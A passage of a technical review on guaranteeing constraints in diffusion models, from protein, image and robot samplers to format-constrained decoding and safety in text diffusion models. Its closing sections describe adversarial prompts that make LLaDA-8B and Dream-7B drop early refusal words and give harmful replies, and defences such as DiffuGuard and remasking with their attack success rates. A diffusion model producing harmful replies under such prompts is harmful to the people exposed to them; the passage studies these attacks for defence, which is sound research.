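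When projection covered only the box and the cone, many atoms ended up on the edges of the permitted region. When it also covered the bonds, the projection program failed to converge for every sample and at every step.

The successful method, developed by the same researchers, leaves the noisy state alone. Each step has three parts:

1. The network predicts the clean protein, x̂₀, from the noisy state.
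2. The program corrects this prediction to get x̃₀.
3. It adds fresh noise to x̃₀ with the shortcut formula, which gives the next, slightly less noisy state.

The correction can be gentle early in the run, when predictions are poor. The program looks for a point that is close to both x̂₀ and C, with a weight w on closeness to C. The result is

x̃₀ = [x̂₀ + w Π(x̂₀)] / (1 + w)

so a weight of 9 removes nine tenths of the distance to the permitted set. Only an infinite weight removes all of it, and the researchers use one for the final step. The guarantee therefore comes from the last correction, while the earlier ones make it more likely that the last correction will be small.

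The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of projecting clean predictions, because the successful method also used the guidance and the centred start from the second row. The theory behind the method assumes that C is fairly regular near its boundary, and Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that protein constraints may not meet this condition.

A harder task required a new piece of protein to form hydrogen bonds with a given target, with bond lengths within 0.2 ångströms of the ideal and angles within 10 degrees. Across 31 targets and 1,000 designs for each, none of the three comparison methods produced a design that satisfied the constraints. Every design from the new method satisfied them, but only 21.0% had a realistic structure, compared with 32.0% for RFDiffusion alone. The other 79.0% were unusable, and each usable design took more than 15 hours of computation on part of one graphics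 processor.

### Adjusting the noisy state through the network

Projecting a clean prediction onto the nearest permitted point can also make it look unlike real data. If a constraint fixes the values of a smooth wave at three moments, projection changes the wave only at those moments and leaves sudden jumps on either side of each.

*Predict-Project-Renoise* starts from an ideal correction that avoids this. Given a noisy state, the program would draw a random clean sample from all the permitted ones that could have led to it, then add noise to return to the same noise level. This correction preserves the distribution of noised permitted data. Repeating it enough times leads to that distribution from any other starting distribution, because Gaussian noise can move a state anywhere.

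Drawing that random clean sample is as hard as computing the exact guidance correction, so the practical algorithm uses a single estimate instead. If D(x) is the network's denoised estimate from the noisy state x, and c measures the violation, the algorithm adjusts x to minimize c(D(x)). It then takes D(x) as the clean sample and adds noise to it. Because every candidate is an output of the network, the corrected sample tends to keep the structure of real data.

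One test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves such as those in a flame front. Each generated wave had to match measurements at three of its 128 time points. *Predict-Project-Renoise* matched them within tolerance in 82.7% of samples, compared with 1.0% for the next best method and 0.8% for projected diffusion. In a set of two-dimensional problems, it reached 79.0% and the next best method reached 31.6%. Two rivals reproduced the permitted distribution about as well there, so its advantage was in meeting the constraint.

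In the wave test, projecting the denoised estimate directly, without passing through the network, produced no samples within the tolerance. Leaving out the renewed noise made the algorithm diverge, so this method relies partly on randomness to meet the constraint.

These success rates are high, but the method can't guarantee success because the program stops adjusting after a fixed number of attempts. In a broader set of wave tests, raising that number from 2 to 32 increased the share of acceptable samples from 33.3% to 95.9% and the computing time from 39 to 305 seconds. In the two-dimensional problems, the share stopped rising at about 78%. The method also needs a constraint with a usable gradient, and the published version handles only constraints written as equations.

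### Constraining only the destination

Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, object that a sampler has no need to keep its intermediate states in the permitted set, because nobody uses them. Their method works with deterministic flow-matching models. At each corrected step, the program takes an ordinary step to a state at time t, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean data. From this state the network predicts both the final sample and the noise n̂ from which the run started. The program finds a permitted final sample x̂ close to the predicted one and sets

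new state = t x̂ + (1 − t) n̂

At the last step, t = 1, so the output is x̂ itself, which is permitted. The proof doesn't assume that the network is accurate, but it relies on the solver finding a permitted point. As with the protein method, the guarantee comes from the last step. The program can also optimize x̂ for a second goal, such as a short path for a robot.

Li and colleagues compared HardFlow with other methods in three simulated tasks. A robot arm had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, some of which were absent from the training data. A ball had to cross a maze while avoiding two forbidden areas. In the third task, a controller had to keep a simple fluid flow within limits that changed over time. The table gives the share of 50 trials with no constraint violations.

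| Method | Robot arm | Maze | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Gradient guidance | 18% | 88% | 64% |
| Projection after every step | 46% | 22% | 100% |
| Projection in the second half of the run | 76% | 30% | 100% |
| HardFlow | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even after 50 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The low figures for projection are surprising, because a successful projection at the last step puts the plan in the permitted set. Either the solver sometimes failed to find a permitted plan, or the simulated robot departed from the plan while carrying it out. Projection worked every time in the fluid task, so its reliability depends on the problem. HardFlow was faster there, taking 8.3 seconds per sample compared with 13.6 for projection. Its solutions also used about half as much control energy, although plain projection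 did not optimize for energy.

HardFlow skips the constraint in the first half of the run, when predictions of the final sample are poor. The results for late projection also suggest that correcting the earliest states has little benefit.

### A tube that narrows

Barrier functions can correct noisy states without constraining them too tightly too early. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the permitted set. In control engineering, a barrier method lets h fall only slowly and stops it at zero, so a vehicle that starts in a safe region stays there.

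Diffusion poses a problem for this approach because each run starts from noise, which is almost always outside C. SafeDiffuser, a robot planner from 2023, lets the plan start outside C and brings it inside by a deadline. According to *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, methods of this type can need very strong corrections near the deadline.

That paper, from 2026, instead starts with a larger permitted region and shrinks it. It adds an allowance ε(t) to the barrier function:

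h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

At the start of the run (t = T), the allowance is at least as large as the violation of the initial noise. It then decreases to zero at t = 0. The states with h̃(x, t) ≥ 0 therefore form a tube that contains the initial noise and narrows to C by the end. For example, if the permitted set is x ≥ 0 and a run starts at −2, the tube can be x ≥ −2 at first, x ≥ −1 halfway through and x ≥ 0 at the end.

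At each step of length Δt, the sampler computes

xₖ₋₁ = xₖ − [f(xₖ, tₖ) + uₖ] Δt + g(tₖ) √Δt ξₖ

Here f is the model's ordinary motion, ξₖ is the step noise, g sets its strength, and uₖ is the correction. The program chooses the smallest uₖ for which

h̃(xₖ₋₁, tₖ₋₁) ≥ (1 − αΔt) h̃(xₖ, tₖ)

where α is a positive constant that limits how fast a run may approach the wall of the tube. If the ordinary step already meets this condition, the correction is zero.

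The proof that the output is permitted takes three steps:

1. At the start, the allowance covers the initial violation, so h̃ ≥ 0.
2. Suppose that h̃ ≥ 0 at some step. As long as αΔt is at most 1, the right-hand side of the condition is non-negative, so h̃ ≥ 0 at the next step too.
3. By repetition, h̃ ≥ 0 at the end. The allowance is then zero, so h(x₀) ≥ 0 and the output lies in C.

The argument doesn't require C to be convex, the network to be accurate or the noise to be small. It covers every possible sequence of draws, so the guarantee holds for every sample, not just with high probability.

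### Correcting after the noise is known

The proof works with unbounded Gaussian noise because the program draws ξₖ before it chooses uₖ. It can therefore calculate exactly where the noise would move the state and cancel whatever part would take the state out of the tube. A drone's controller can't do this with wind, because it must act before it knows the next gust.

Whether the program chooses its push before or after the random draw matters even in one dimension. Suppose a state is at 0, the permitted set is x ≥ 0, and the next step adds a standard Gaussian number. If the program must choose its push before the draw, a push of 3.7 reduces the chance of a violation to about 1 in 10,000, and no finite push reduces it to zero. If it chooses the push after the draw, it can do nothing when the draw is positive and add just enough to return to 0 when the draw is negative. This prevents every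 violation with an average push of only 0.4.

Jazibiyya and colleagues' premise that random sampling makes constraints hard to guarantee therefore does not always hold. A program that can compute the constraint and the needed correction can account for each random draw as it occurs.

The theorem assumes that a suitable correction exists at every step, but the published condition is sometimes impossible to meet. In one of the paper's image tests, h for each pixel is 0.005 minus the squared distance from a target colour, so it can never exceed 0.005. In a run of 200 steps from t = 1 to t = 0, a pixel could start at a squared distance of 1 and reach the target colour exactly halfway through. With the paper's α of 0.5 and a steadily shrinking allowance, the condition would then require h to be at least 0.0088 at the next step, which is impossible for any colour. The proof requires only h̃ ≥ 0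 at the next step, which this pixel would satisfy without any correction, so a looser condition would remove the problem.

### What the code leaves unproved

The published program also doesn't enforce the condition exactly. Finding the smallest correction can be difficult when h is complicated, so the program approximates h with a straight line near the current state. The correction then has a simple formula, but it can fall short. For example, if the permitted set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with h(x) = 1 − x², and the state is at 2, the straight-line approximation reaches zero at 1.25. That point is still outside the permitted set, because h is −0.56 there.

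Smaller steps reduce this error, but the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/Δt. With a deterministic sampler, the error per step is proportional to (Δt)², so the total still shrinks as the steps get smaller. With step noise, the error per step is proportional to Δt, so the worst-case total may not shrink. The paper states that it has no bound on the accumulated violation.

The paper reports no violations in the final samples of any of its experiments. The error of the straight-line approximation varied with the schedule for shrinking the allowance. From the same initial noise, the largest error in a single step was between 5.8 and 10.0 for three schedules and 22.7 for a fourth. The paper attributes the highest figure to late narrowing, but that schedule's formula, ε(t) = ε(T) (t/T)³, removes seven eighths of the allowance in the first half of the run. A developer who needs certainty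 can compute h for the finished sample and discard or project it if h is negative, which restores the guarantee without assuming anything about the earlier steps.

Latent diffusion is harder to constrain because the sampler works on a compressed array z, while the constraint applies to the decoded picture D(z). The researchers used h(D(z)) as the barrier function in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and asked for a particular window in one corner of a bedroom. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and had the wrong colours.

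The paper attributes this to the decoder, which can map several different arrays to nearly the same picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because if h(D(z)) ≥ 0 held for the final array, the decoded picture would satisfy the constraint by definition. More probably, the straight-line approximation is poor for a function as complicated as a decoder, or no array decodes to exactly the required window. The paper suggests correcting the pixels after decoding.

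### A one-step check of the distribution bound

Besides the guarantee, the paper claims a limit on how far the corrections shift the distribution of outputs. It measures the shift by the KL divergence of the corrected outputs from the original ones, and states that

KL divergence ≤ ½ E[Σ ‖uₖ‖² Δt / g(tₖ)²]

where E is the average over corrected runs. A run with a single step is enough to test this. Let the run start at 0 with no ordinary motion, and set g and Δt to 1. Without a correction, the output is the noise draw ξ, a standard Gaussian number. Let the permitted set be x ≥ 0.

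The smallest correction has size max(−ξ, 0), and the corrected output is max(ξ, 0). The average of ξ² is 1, and by symmetry the negative draws contribute half of it. The formula therefore gives

½ E[max(−ξ, 0)²] = ½ × ½ = 0.25

But half of the corrected outputs are exactly 0. The original Gaussian gives that single value zero probability, so the true divergence is infinite.

A divergence of 0.25 would be too low for any method that always satisfies this constraint. As in the theory behind the least-action barrier, the divergence must be at least −log P(C), where P(C) is the probability that a sample from the original model lands in C. Here the minimum is log 2, or about 0.69, and rejection sampling achieves it.

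The proof is mistaken because it fixes the noise draw and then compares the corrected and uncorrected next states as two Gaussian distributions with different centres. Once the draw is fixed, each next state is a single point. The formula is valid for corrections chosen before the draw, but guaranteeing the constraint requires choosing the correction after seeing the noise, which invalidates the bound.

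The proof that outputs lie in C is unaffected. However, the claim that the method provably stays close to the original model loses its support, as does the argument, based on the same formula, that corrections disturb the distribution least when the noise is strong. The claim about strong noise may well be true in practice, since early steps mostly settle the coarse features, but it has to be shown by experiment.

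Samples also pile up on the boundary in more realistic runs. In a test with the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the model generated whole trajectories of 1,000 time steps that had to obey the governing equations within a small tolerance. The corrected trajectory shown in the paper used up almost the entire tolerance, ending with h close to 0. This is expected from a method that makes the smallest correction and stops as soon as the sample is permitted.

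### What the corrections cost in practice

The image tests used an existing model that generates images of bedrooms 256 pixels wide. The corrections forced a 50-by-70-pixel patch to match a given picture of a window, while the model filled in the rest. The window appeared as required in runs of both 50 and 200 steps, and the surrounding room looked coherent with 200 steps.

The researchers masked the window and compared 500 corrected pictures with 500 uncorrected ones to measure the effect on the rest of the picture. The Vendi score, which measures variety, fell from 7.35 to about 6.6. They attribute this drop of a tenth to every picture containing the same window, which suits some rooms better than others. FID was about 47 for every schedule, but with so few pictures FID is high even between two sets from the same model, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. The Kernel Inception Distance,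 a related measure that small samples do not inflate, was 0.010 with an uncertainty of 0.002. The corrections therefore did change the rest of the picture, though this number alone doesn't show whether a viewer would notice.

In another test, the lower third of the picture had to be dark. Projecting after every step produced what looked like a strip of black tape across the room, while the narrowing tube produced dark furniture. The comparison is based on a few example pictures.

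The researchers also switched the corrections off at different points in a run. Without corrections in the last 5% of the run, the window looked the same as before. Without them in the last 30%, the window lost the fine bars across the glass. With corrections only in the first 10%, the model replaced the window with part of a bed. Early corrections alone are not enough, because later denoising steps can undo them.

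The robot test used a model that plans the movements of an arm pushing a T-shaped block. Jerky movements can damage motors, so the constraint limited how sharply a planned path could bend on average. Over 100 episodes, the original model broke this limit an average of 14 times per episode, and a faster version without step noise broke it 19 times. With corrections, the planned paths never broke the limit, and the arm scored 0.92 on the task, the same as before. Planning took 63 milliseconds instead of 47, which is fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second. The slowdown was smaller for the bedroom pictures, at about 13%.

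The robot result was so favourable partly because a smooth path was compatible with the task. When the permitted outputs lie far from anything the model would produce, the corrections have to be larger, which the paper predicts will reduce quality. The protein designs that met every constraint but had unrealistic structures are an extreme example.

### Constraints that a program can compute

All these methods need a function that measures how far a sample is from the permitted set, and most also need its gradient. Developers can derive this function from physical equations, pixel values or obstacle positions. For content rules, they have to use a score from another network instead.

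Li and colleagues edited photographs of faces to match prompts such as "A photo of an old face." To preserve the person's identity, they required each edited picture to stay within a fixed distance of the original according to LPIPS, a network that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. Meeting this limit did not guarantee a recognisable face or a good picture. HardFlow met it in all the edits, which were based on 200 photographs and five prompts. A relaxed form of projection combined with guidance met it in 93.9% of them, but many of its pictures were visibly degraded despite acceptable scores.

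In work on the narrowing tube, CLIP scores and trained classifiers failed on several occasions as barrier functions for image content. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence. The condition on h̃ then held without any correction, so the program left those images unchanged.

Even a classifier that is right about most pictures would be more likely to err on corrected ones, because the smallest correction moves a rejected picture only just past the classifier's threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. A developer can require a wider margin, which means changing the picture more, but the margin needed depends on the classifier's errors, and the proof contains no information about those.

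## Constraints on text written by diffusion models

Developers of diffusion models that write text can guarantee many constraints that a program can check exactly, even though sampling remains random. For example, they can guarantee that a reply is valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. No program can check exactly whether a reply is harmless, so developers can only lower the rate of harmful replies.

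### Filling in hidden words

Text models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Since a token can't be slightly noisy, the usual method is masked diffusion. The forward process hides each token with a probability that rises from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones.

To write a reply, the sampler starts with every position hidden and repeats three operations:

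1. The network calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each hidden position.
2. The sampler draws a token for each hidden position, or simply takes the most probable one.
3. It keeps some of these tokens, usually those with the highest probabilities, and hides the rest again.

The model can fill positions in any order, although many systems divide a long reply into blocks and finish one block before starting the next. Every run starts from the same fully hidden text instead of random noise, so randomness comes only from the draws made during the run. A sampler that always takes the most probable token is therefore deterministic.

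Once the sampler keeps a token, that token normally stays until the end. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to correct early mistakes as an advantage of diffusion over left-to-right writing, but the standard masked sampler doesn't use this ability.

### Why separate choices can clash

Filling several positions at once causes a problem that Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, illustrate with the strings "1." and ".1". Suppose that 60% of the training texts are "1." and 40% are ".1", and that the constraint requires one digit and one decimal point. With both positions hidden, a perfect network gives "1" a probability of 60% in the first position and 40% in the second. If the sampler draws the two tokens separately, the results are:

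| Text | Probability | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Yes |
| .1 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Yes |
| 11 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | No |
| .. | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | No |

Almost half of the outputs violate the constraint, even though the network is perfect and none of the training text violates it. If the sampler filled one position at a time, the network's prediction for the second token would depend on the first, and no output would violate the constraint. These violations therefore come from taking too large a step, much like the errors of image samplers that use few steps.

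In *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Dream-7B, an open diffusion model, to write JSON in replies of up to 256 tokens. With 256 steps, enough to fill one position at a time, 97.4% of the replies had valid syntax. With fewer steps, the model had to fill several positions at once, and the share fell to 86.8% at 128 steps and 7.8% at 16.

Random sampling can make a model break a required format more often. Dang and Ermon had models write function calls, which are instructions that a program can execute. When Dream-7B always took the most probable token, 86.7% of its calls had the required format, but with ordinary random sampling only 31.2% did. For LLaDA-8B, another open diffusion model, the drop was much smaller, from 89.5% to 84.7%. Even without random sampling, more than a tenth of each model's calls broke the format.

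### Keeping a valid completion within reach

A language model that writes from left to right can follow a format by blocking every token that would break it. A diffusion model's partial texts have gaps, so its decoder, the program that turns the network's probabilities into text, must keep only partial texts whose gaps can still be filled in a way that fits the format.

For many formats, a finite automaton can make this check. It reads a text token by token and moves between a fixed number of states. In the example, the states are "nothing read", "digit read", "point read", "complete" and "failed", and the text is valid if the automaton ends in "complete". A regular expression is a compact notation for a pattern that such an automaton can check.

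Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, use the automaton to find the most probable text that fits a regular expression. Let W(i, q) be the highest probability of any series of i tokens that leads to state q. The program calculates it one position at a time:

W(i + 1, q) = max over q′ of [W(i, q′) × V(q′, q)]

V(q′, q) is the probability of the most likely token at position i + 1 that moves the automaton from q′ to q. After the last position, the program picks the most probable state from which the pattern can still be completed and traces back the tokens that led to it.

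Suppose an imperfect network gives "1" a probability of 60% in the first position and 90% in the second. A program that works from left to right would choose "1" and then have to choose the point, producing "1.", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. DINGO also evaluates ".1", which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and selects it.

In a test with four models, every JSON object that DINGO produced matched the required structure, compared with 15% to 87% of those produced without constraints. DINGO added less than 3% to the running time. Left-to-right blocking was much less reliable, and for one version of Dream-7B it reduced the share of correct objects from 85% to 30%. On mathematical word problems, all of DINGO's answers had valid syntax, compared with 33% to 61% without constraints. However, only 23% to 36% of its answers were correct, up from 17% to 32%.

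Suresh and colleagues prove only that the output can be continued to a valid text, because a later block may finish it. Dang and Ermon require the text to be valid at its full length, and they also allow random sampling. Let B(i, q) be the probability that separate draws for all positions after i would take the automaton from state q to a valid end. The program calculates B backwards from the last position:

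B(i, q) = Σ pᵢ₊₁(v) B(i + 1, q after v)

The sum runs over all tokens v. Here, pᵢ₊₁(v) is the network's probability for v at position i + 1, and "q after v" is the state that v leads to from q. At the last position, B is 1 for valid end states and 0 for the others. The program then draws the tokens from left to right, choosing v with a probability proportional to pᵢ₊₁(v) B(i + 1, q after v).

B has the same role as H, the chance of compliance in the exact guidance correction. Computing H is infeasible for most image constraints, but a program can calculate B quickly because the draws are independent and the automaton has a limited number of states.

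In the example with the perfect network, "1" gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 as the first token, and "." gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The sampler therefore writes "1." 69% of the time and ".1" 31% of the time, and never writes anything else.

At every step, the program draws a complete draft that satisfies the constraint. Whichever tokens it keeps, the rest of the draft is one valid way to fill the gaps, so the next step can also produce a valid draft. The last step keeps its whole draft, so the final text is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint for every possible random draw, regardless of the network's accuracy.

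The method distorts the proportions of the permitted texts. The training texts were split 60 to 40, but the method's output was split 69 to 31. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling exactly from the whole model's distribution, restricted to permitted texts, is intractable, so they apply the restriction to each step separately.

Their method raised the accuracy of Dream-7B's function calls under random sampling from 22.3% to 69.0%. A straightforward version more than doubled the running time. A faster version added only 4% by repeatedly splitting the text in half and working on the halves in parallel.

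Enforcing a valid format makes more answers correct only when format errors were causing the wrong answers. With deterministic sampling, the method increased the share of database queries in the right format from 72.2% to 100%, but the share of correct queries rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%. On small Sudoku puzzles, the share of correct solutions rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, although the automaton enforced only the layout and the digits already given. An automaton that also checked the rows and columns would have been exponentially larger.

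### Nested formats and limited space

Programming languages allow brackets within brackets to any depth, which a finite automaton cannot track. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) presents a decoder for these grammars. Whenever the model proposes a token, the decoder checks whether any text that fits the grammar contains the visible pieces, including the new token, in the right order, with anything in the gaps. If no such text exists, it rejects the token.

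Zhang and colleagues point out that this check can let a run reach a dead end because it assumes that a gap can hold any number of tokens. For example, a "for" loop in C++ needs two semicolons between its brackets. If the model closes the brackets with only one hidden position between them, the check accepts the closing bracket even though there is usually no room for both semicolons.

When a run gets stuck, Mündler and colleagues' program fills the gaps with a valid completion derived from the grammar. This makes almost every output valid but few more of them useful. When DreamCoder 7B, a model specialised in code, wrote C++ programs, the constraint alone raised the share with valid syntax from 11.0% to 19.0%, and completing the failed runs raised it to 99.2%. The share that worked rose from 3.7% to 4.9% with the constraint, and to 5.2% with the completions as well.

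Zhang and colleagues' program checks each proposed token by filling the gaps before the last visible token ten times, using random draws from the network's probabilities. It accepts the token if at least one of the ten results can be continued to a valid text. Every accepted token therefore comes with a known way to fill the gaps, but the program may reject a token that could have led to a valid text. In tests on partial texts with a known valid completion, the program found one within ten attempts in 98.1% of cases for Dream-7B and 97.3% for LLaDA-8B.

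Across four models and five formats, between 89.3% and 99.7% of the outputs had valid syntax. The rest all reached the 256-token limit. The method guarantees that a valid ending always exists, but not that it fits within that limit. On average, the method took 28% longer than unconstrained generation for C++, but about 60% less time for chemical formulas, because the unconstrained models often added explanations in ordinary language.

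The table compares the four decoders on JSON tasks with Dream-7B.

| Decoder | Valid without constraint | Valid with constraint | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 87% | 100% | 2% |
| Mündler and colleagues | 22.4% | 100% | 30% (median over all tests) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 86.8% | 99.0% | 13% |
| Dang and Ermon, random sampling | 31.2% | 100% | 4% |

The rates without constraints differ so much partly because the tests used different tasks, numbers of steps and amounts of randomness. For example, Mündler and colleagues used 32 steps for 256 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used 128.

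### A toxicity score as the constraint

Suresh and colleagues note that formal languages cannot describe toxicity. Strictly speaking, an automaton exists for any finite list of texts, including the list of all harmless replies of up to 128 tokens, but nobody can write that list.

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, replace the missing definition with a classifier's score. After each denoising step, their program looks for new token probabilities y that are as close as possible to the model's probabilities x′, while the most probable text under y scores no higher than a threshold. This is a form of projection that measures distance by KL divergence. The program approximates it by minimising

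KL(x′ ‖ y) + λΔ(y) + (μ/2) Δ(y)²

where Δ(y) is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. It increases the penalties λ and μ for as long as a violation remains.

Cardei and colleagues report "zero constraint violations". For toxicity, this means that none of 1,000 texts scored above the threshold, whereas 32.1% of the unconstrained model's texts did at the strictest setting. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. More importantly, the score comes from a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled online comments. If this classifier gives an insulting text a low score, the text satisfies the constraint, and as with guided images, searching for a good score may favour texts that the classifier misjudges.

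The zero violation rates for other constraints are stronger evidence. One test required a given word at a given position, which a program can check exactly, and violations fell from 97.5% to zero. Another required generated molecules to be easy to synthesise. A trained network steered the sampler, but a separate program scored the results and found no violations among the valid molecules. At the strictest threshold, however, the number of valid molecules fell from 895 to 353.

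Cardei and colleagues prove that each step removes a share of the remaining distance to the permitted set but may add a small error, so their theorem doesn't guarantee zero violations. They also assume that the set is fairly regular near its boundary, which is hard to verify when a neural classifier defines the set. Suresh and colleagues object that the method may not converge to a permitted text, although it did in every case Cardei and colleagues tested.

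The toxicity constraint also made the texts less predictable to another language model. Their average perplexity rose from 46.7 to 61.6 at the strictest setting, and lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent text. Their average coherence rating, also generated by a language model, barely changed.

### When a refusal takes hold

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals often start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked such words in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. "Sorry" and "can't" most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of the denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of the positions in the reply.

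These signals usually appeared in unsafe replies too. In 98% of LLaDA-8B's unsafe replies, a refusal word was at some point the most probable token at one of the first 16 positions. But the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4.1% of the unsafe replies, compared with 98% of the safe ones. In unsafe replies, the signal lasted an average of 7 steps before the sampler fixed a token, compared with 21 steps in safe ones. Dream-7B showed the same pattern.

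In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) show that the timing has a causal effect. They forced the first word of LLaDA-8B's reply to be "Sorry" at different points in a 64-step run. The earlier they inserted the word, the more it reduced the share of harmful replies. An early insertion reduced the share by about 23 percentage points more than one in the middle of the run.

Wang and colleagues also found that fixing a refusal word had little effect after the first few steps. This is weaker evidence about timing, because their program intervened only if a refusal word was the top prediction at the chosen step. Late interventions may have had less effect partly because they happened in fewer runs.

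The effect of a refusal also depends on its position. Wang and colleagues tested a version of LLaDA-8B without safety training by placing "I'm sorry, I can't help you." in the reply before the first denoising step. The share of harmful replies fell from 86.3% to 7.7% when the refusal came at the beginning, but only to 41.9% when it came three quarters of the way through. Even when the sampler can't remove a refusal, it can still generate harmful text around it.

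Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how long signs of harm last. They rated each token by comparing the network's internal activity at that position with its typical activity for harmful content. In runs where an adversarial prompt succeeded, 80% of the tokens that were risky when the sampler fixed them were still rated risky 32 steps later, and 72% were after 96 steps. In runs where the prompt failed, the figures were 64% and 60%. The standard process doesn't change a token once it is fixed, so its rating could change only because of the words added later, and these usually didn't make risky tokens look harmless. The difference between the two groups is modest, so persistence alone doesn't determine the outcome.

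Images have critical windows, but no pixel is formally fixed before the last step, so later steps can undo an early correction, as they did in the bedroom pictures. In masked text, a kept word can't change unless the sampler hides it again, and a single early word can influence everything written after it. Jazibiyya and colleagues' second premise, that small early deviations can grow, therefore fits masked text well. This permanence also helps with formal constraints, because a token that the decoder has checked can't be lost later. Some text models learn to undo random token swaps instead of filling in hidden tokens, and these models can still change a word late in the run.

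### Fixing refusals early and reopening risky words

Wang and colleagues' defence is designed to keep refusals from fading. During the early steps, the program adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal words at each of the first positions. If the total stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, and clearly above the total for words such as "sure", the program fixes the most probable refusal word at that position. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, this reduced unsafe replies from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream-7B and from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA-8B. On another collection, LLaDA-8B's rate rose from 1.3% to 1.6%. Accuracy on mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point, but such tasks rarely resemble harmful requests, so these results are weak evidence about unnecessary refusals.

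Li and colleagues found that more randomness can make a model safer. The standard sampler keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities, and under adversarial prompts these often belong to a harmful reply. Choosing the tokens to keep at random made refusal words more likely to be kept and reduced the share of harmful replies by about 10 percentage points on one collection of prompts, though the text became less fluent. Their defence, DiffuGuard, therefore uses a lot of randomness in the early steps and reduces it to zero by the end. It also checks the text in blocks, hides suspicious parts again and rewrites them with lower probabilities for harmful words. Across six types of adversarial prompt, DiffuGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 47.9% to 14.7%.

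Lee and colleagues also let the program replace words it has already written. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier examines the network's internal activity. If it detects an unsafe reply, the program hides the whole block again, along with up to 80% of the user's prompt, and rewrites the block. Throughout the run, the program also shifts the network's internal activity towards patterns typical of refusals, more strongly when the text looks riskier.

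Lee and colleagues compared this method with DiffuGuard and with a simple safety reminder in the prompt. The table gives the share of harmful replies on HarmBench, averaged over three types of adversarial prompt and two judge models.

| Defence | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 21.3% |
| Safety reminder | 50.5% | 14.7% |
| DiffuGuard | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | 24.9% | 19.3% |

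In this retest, DiffuGuard helped LLaDA-8B but doubled the rate of harmful replies from Dream-7B. The reminder was the best defence for Dream-7B but made no difference for LLaDA-8B. Only Lee and colleagues' method improved both models, but it helped Dream-7B only slightly, and LLaDA-8B still gave a harmful reply about a quarter of the time. Against the most effective type of adversarial prompt, the method still failed in 64% of cases.
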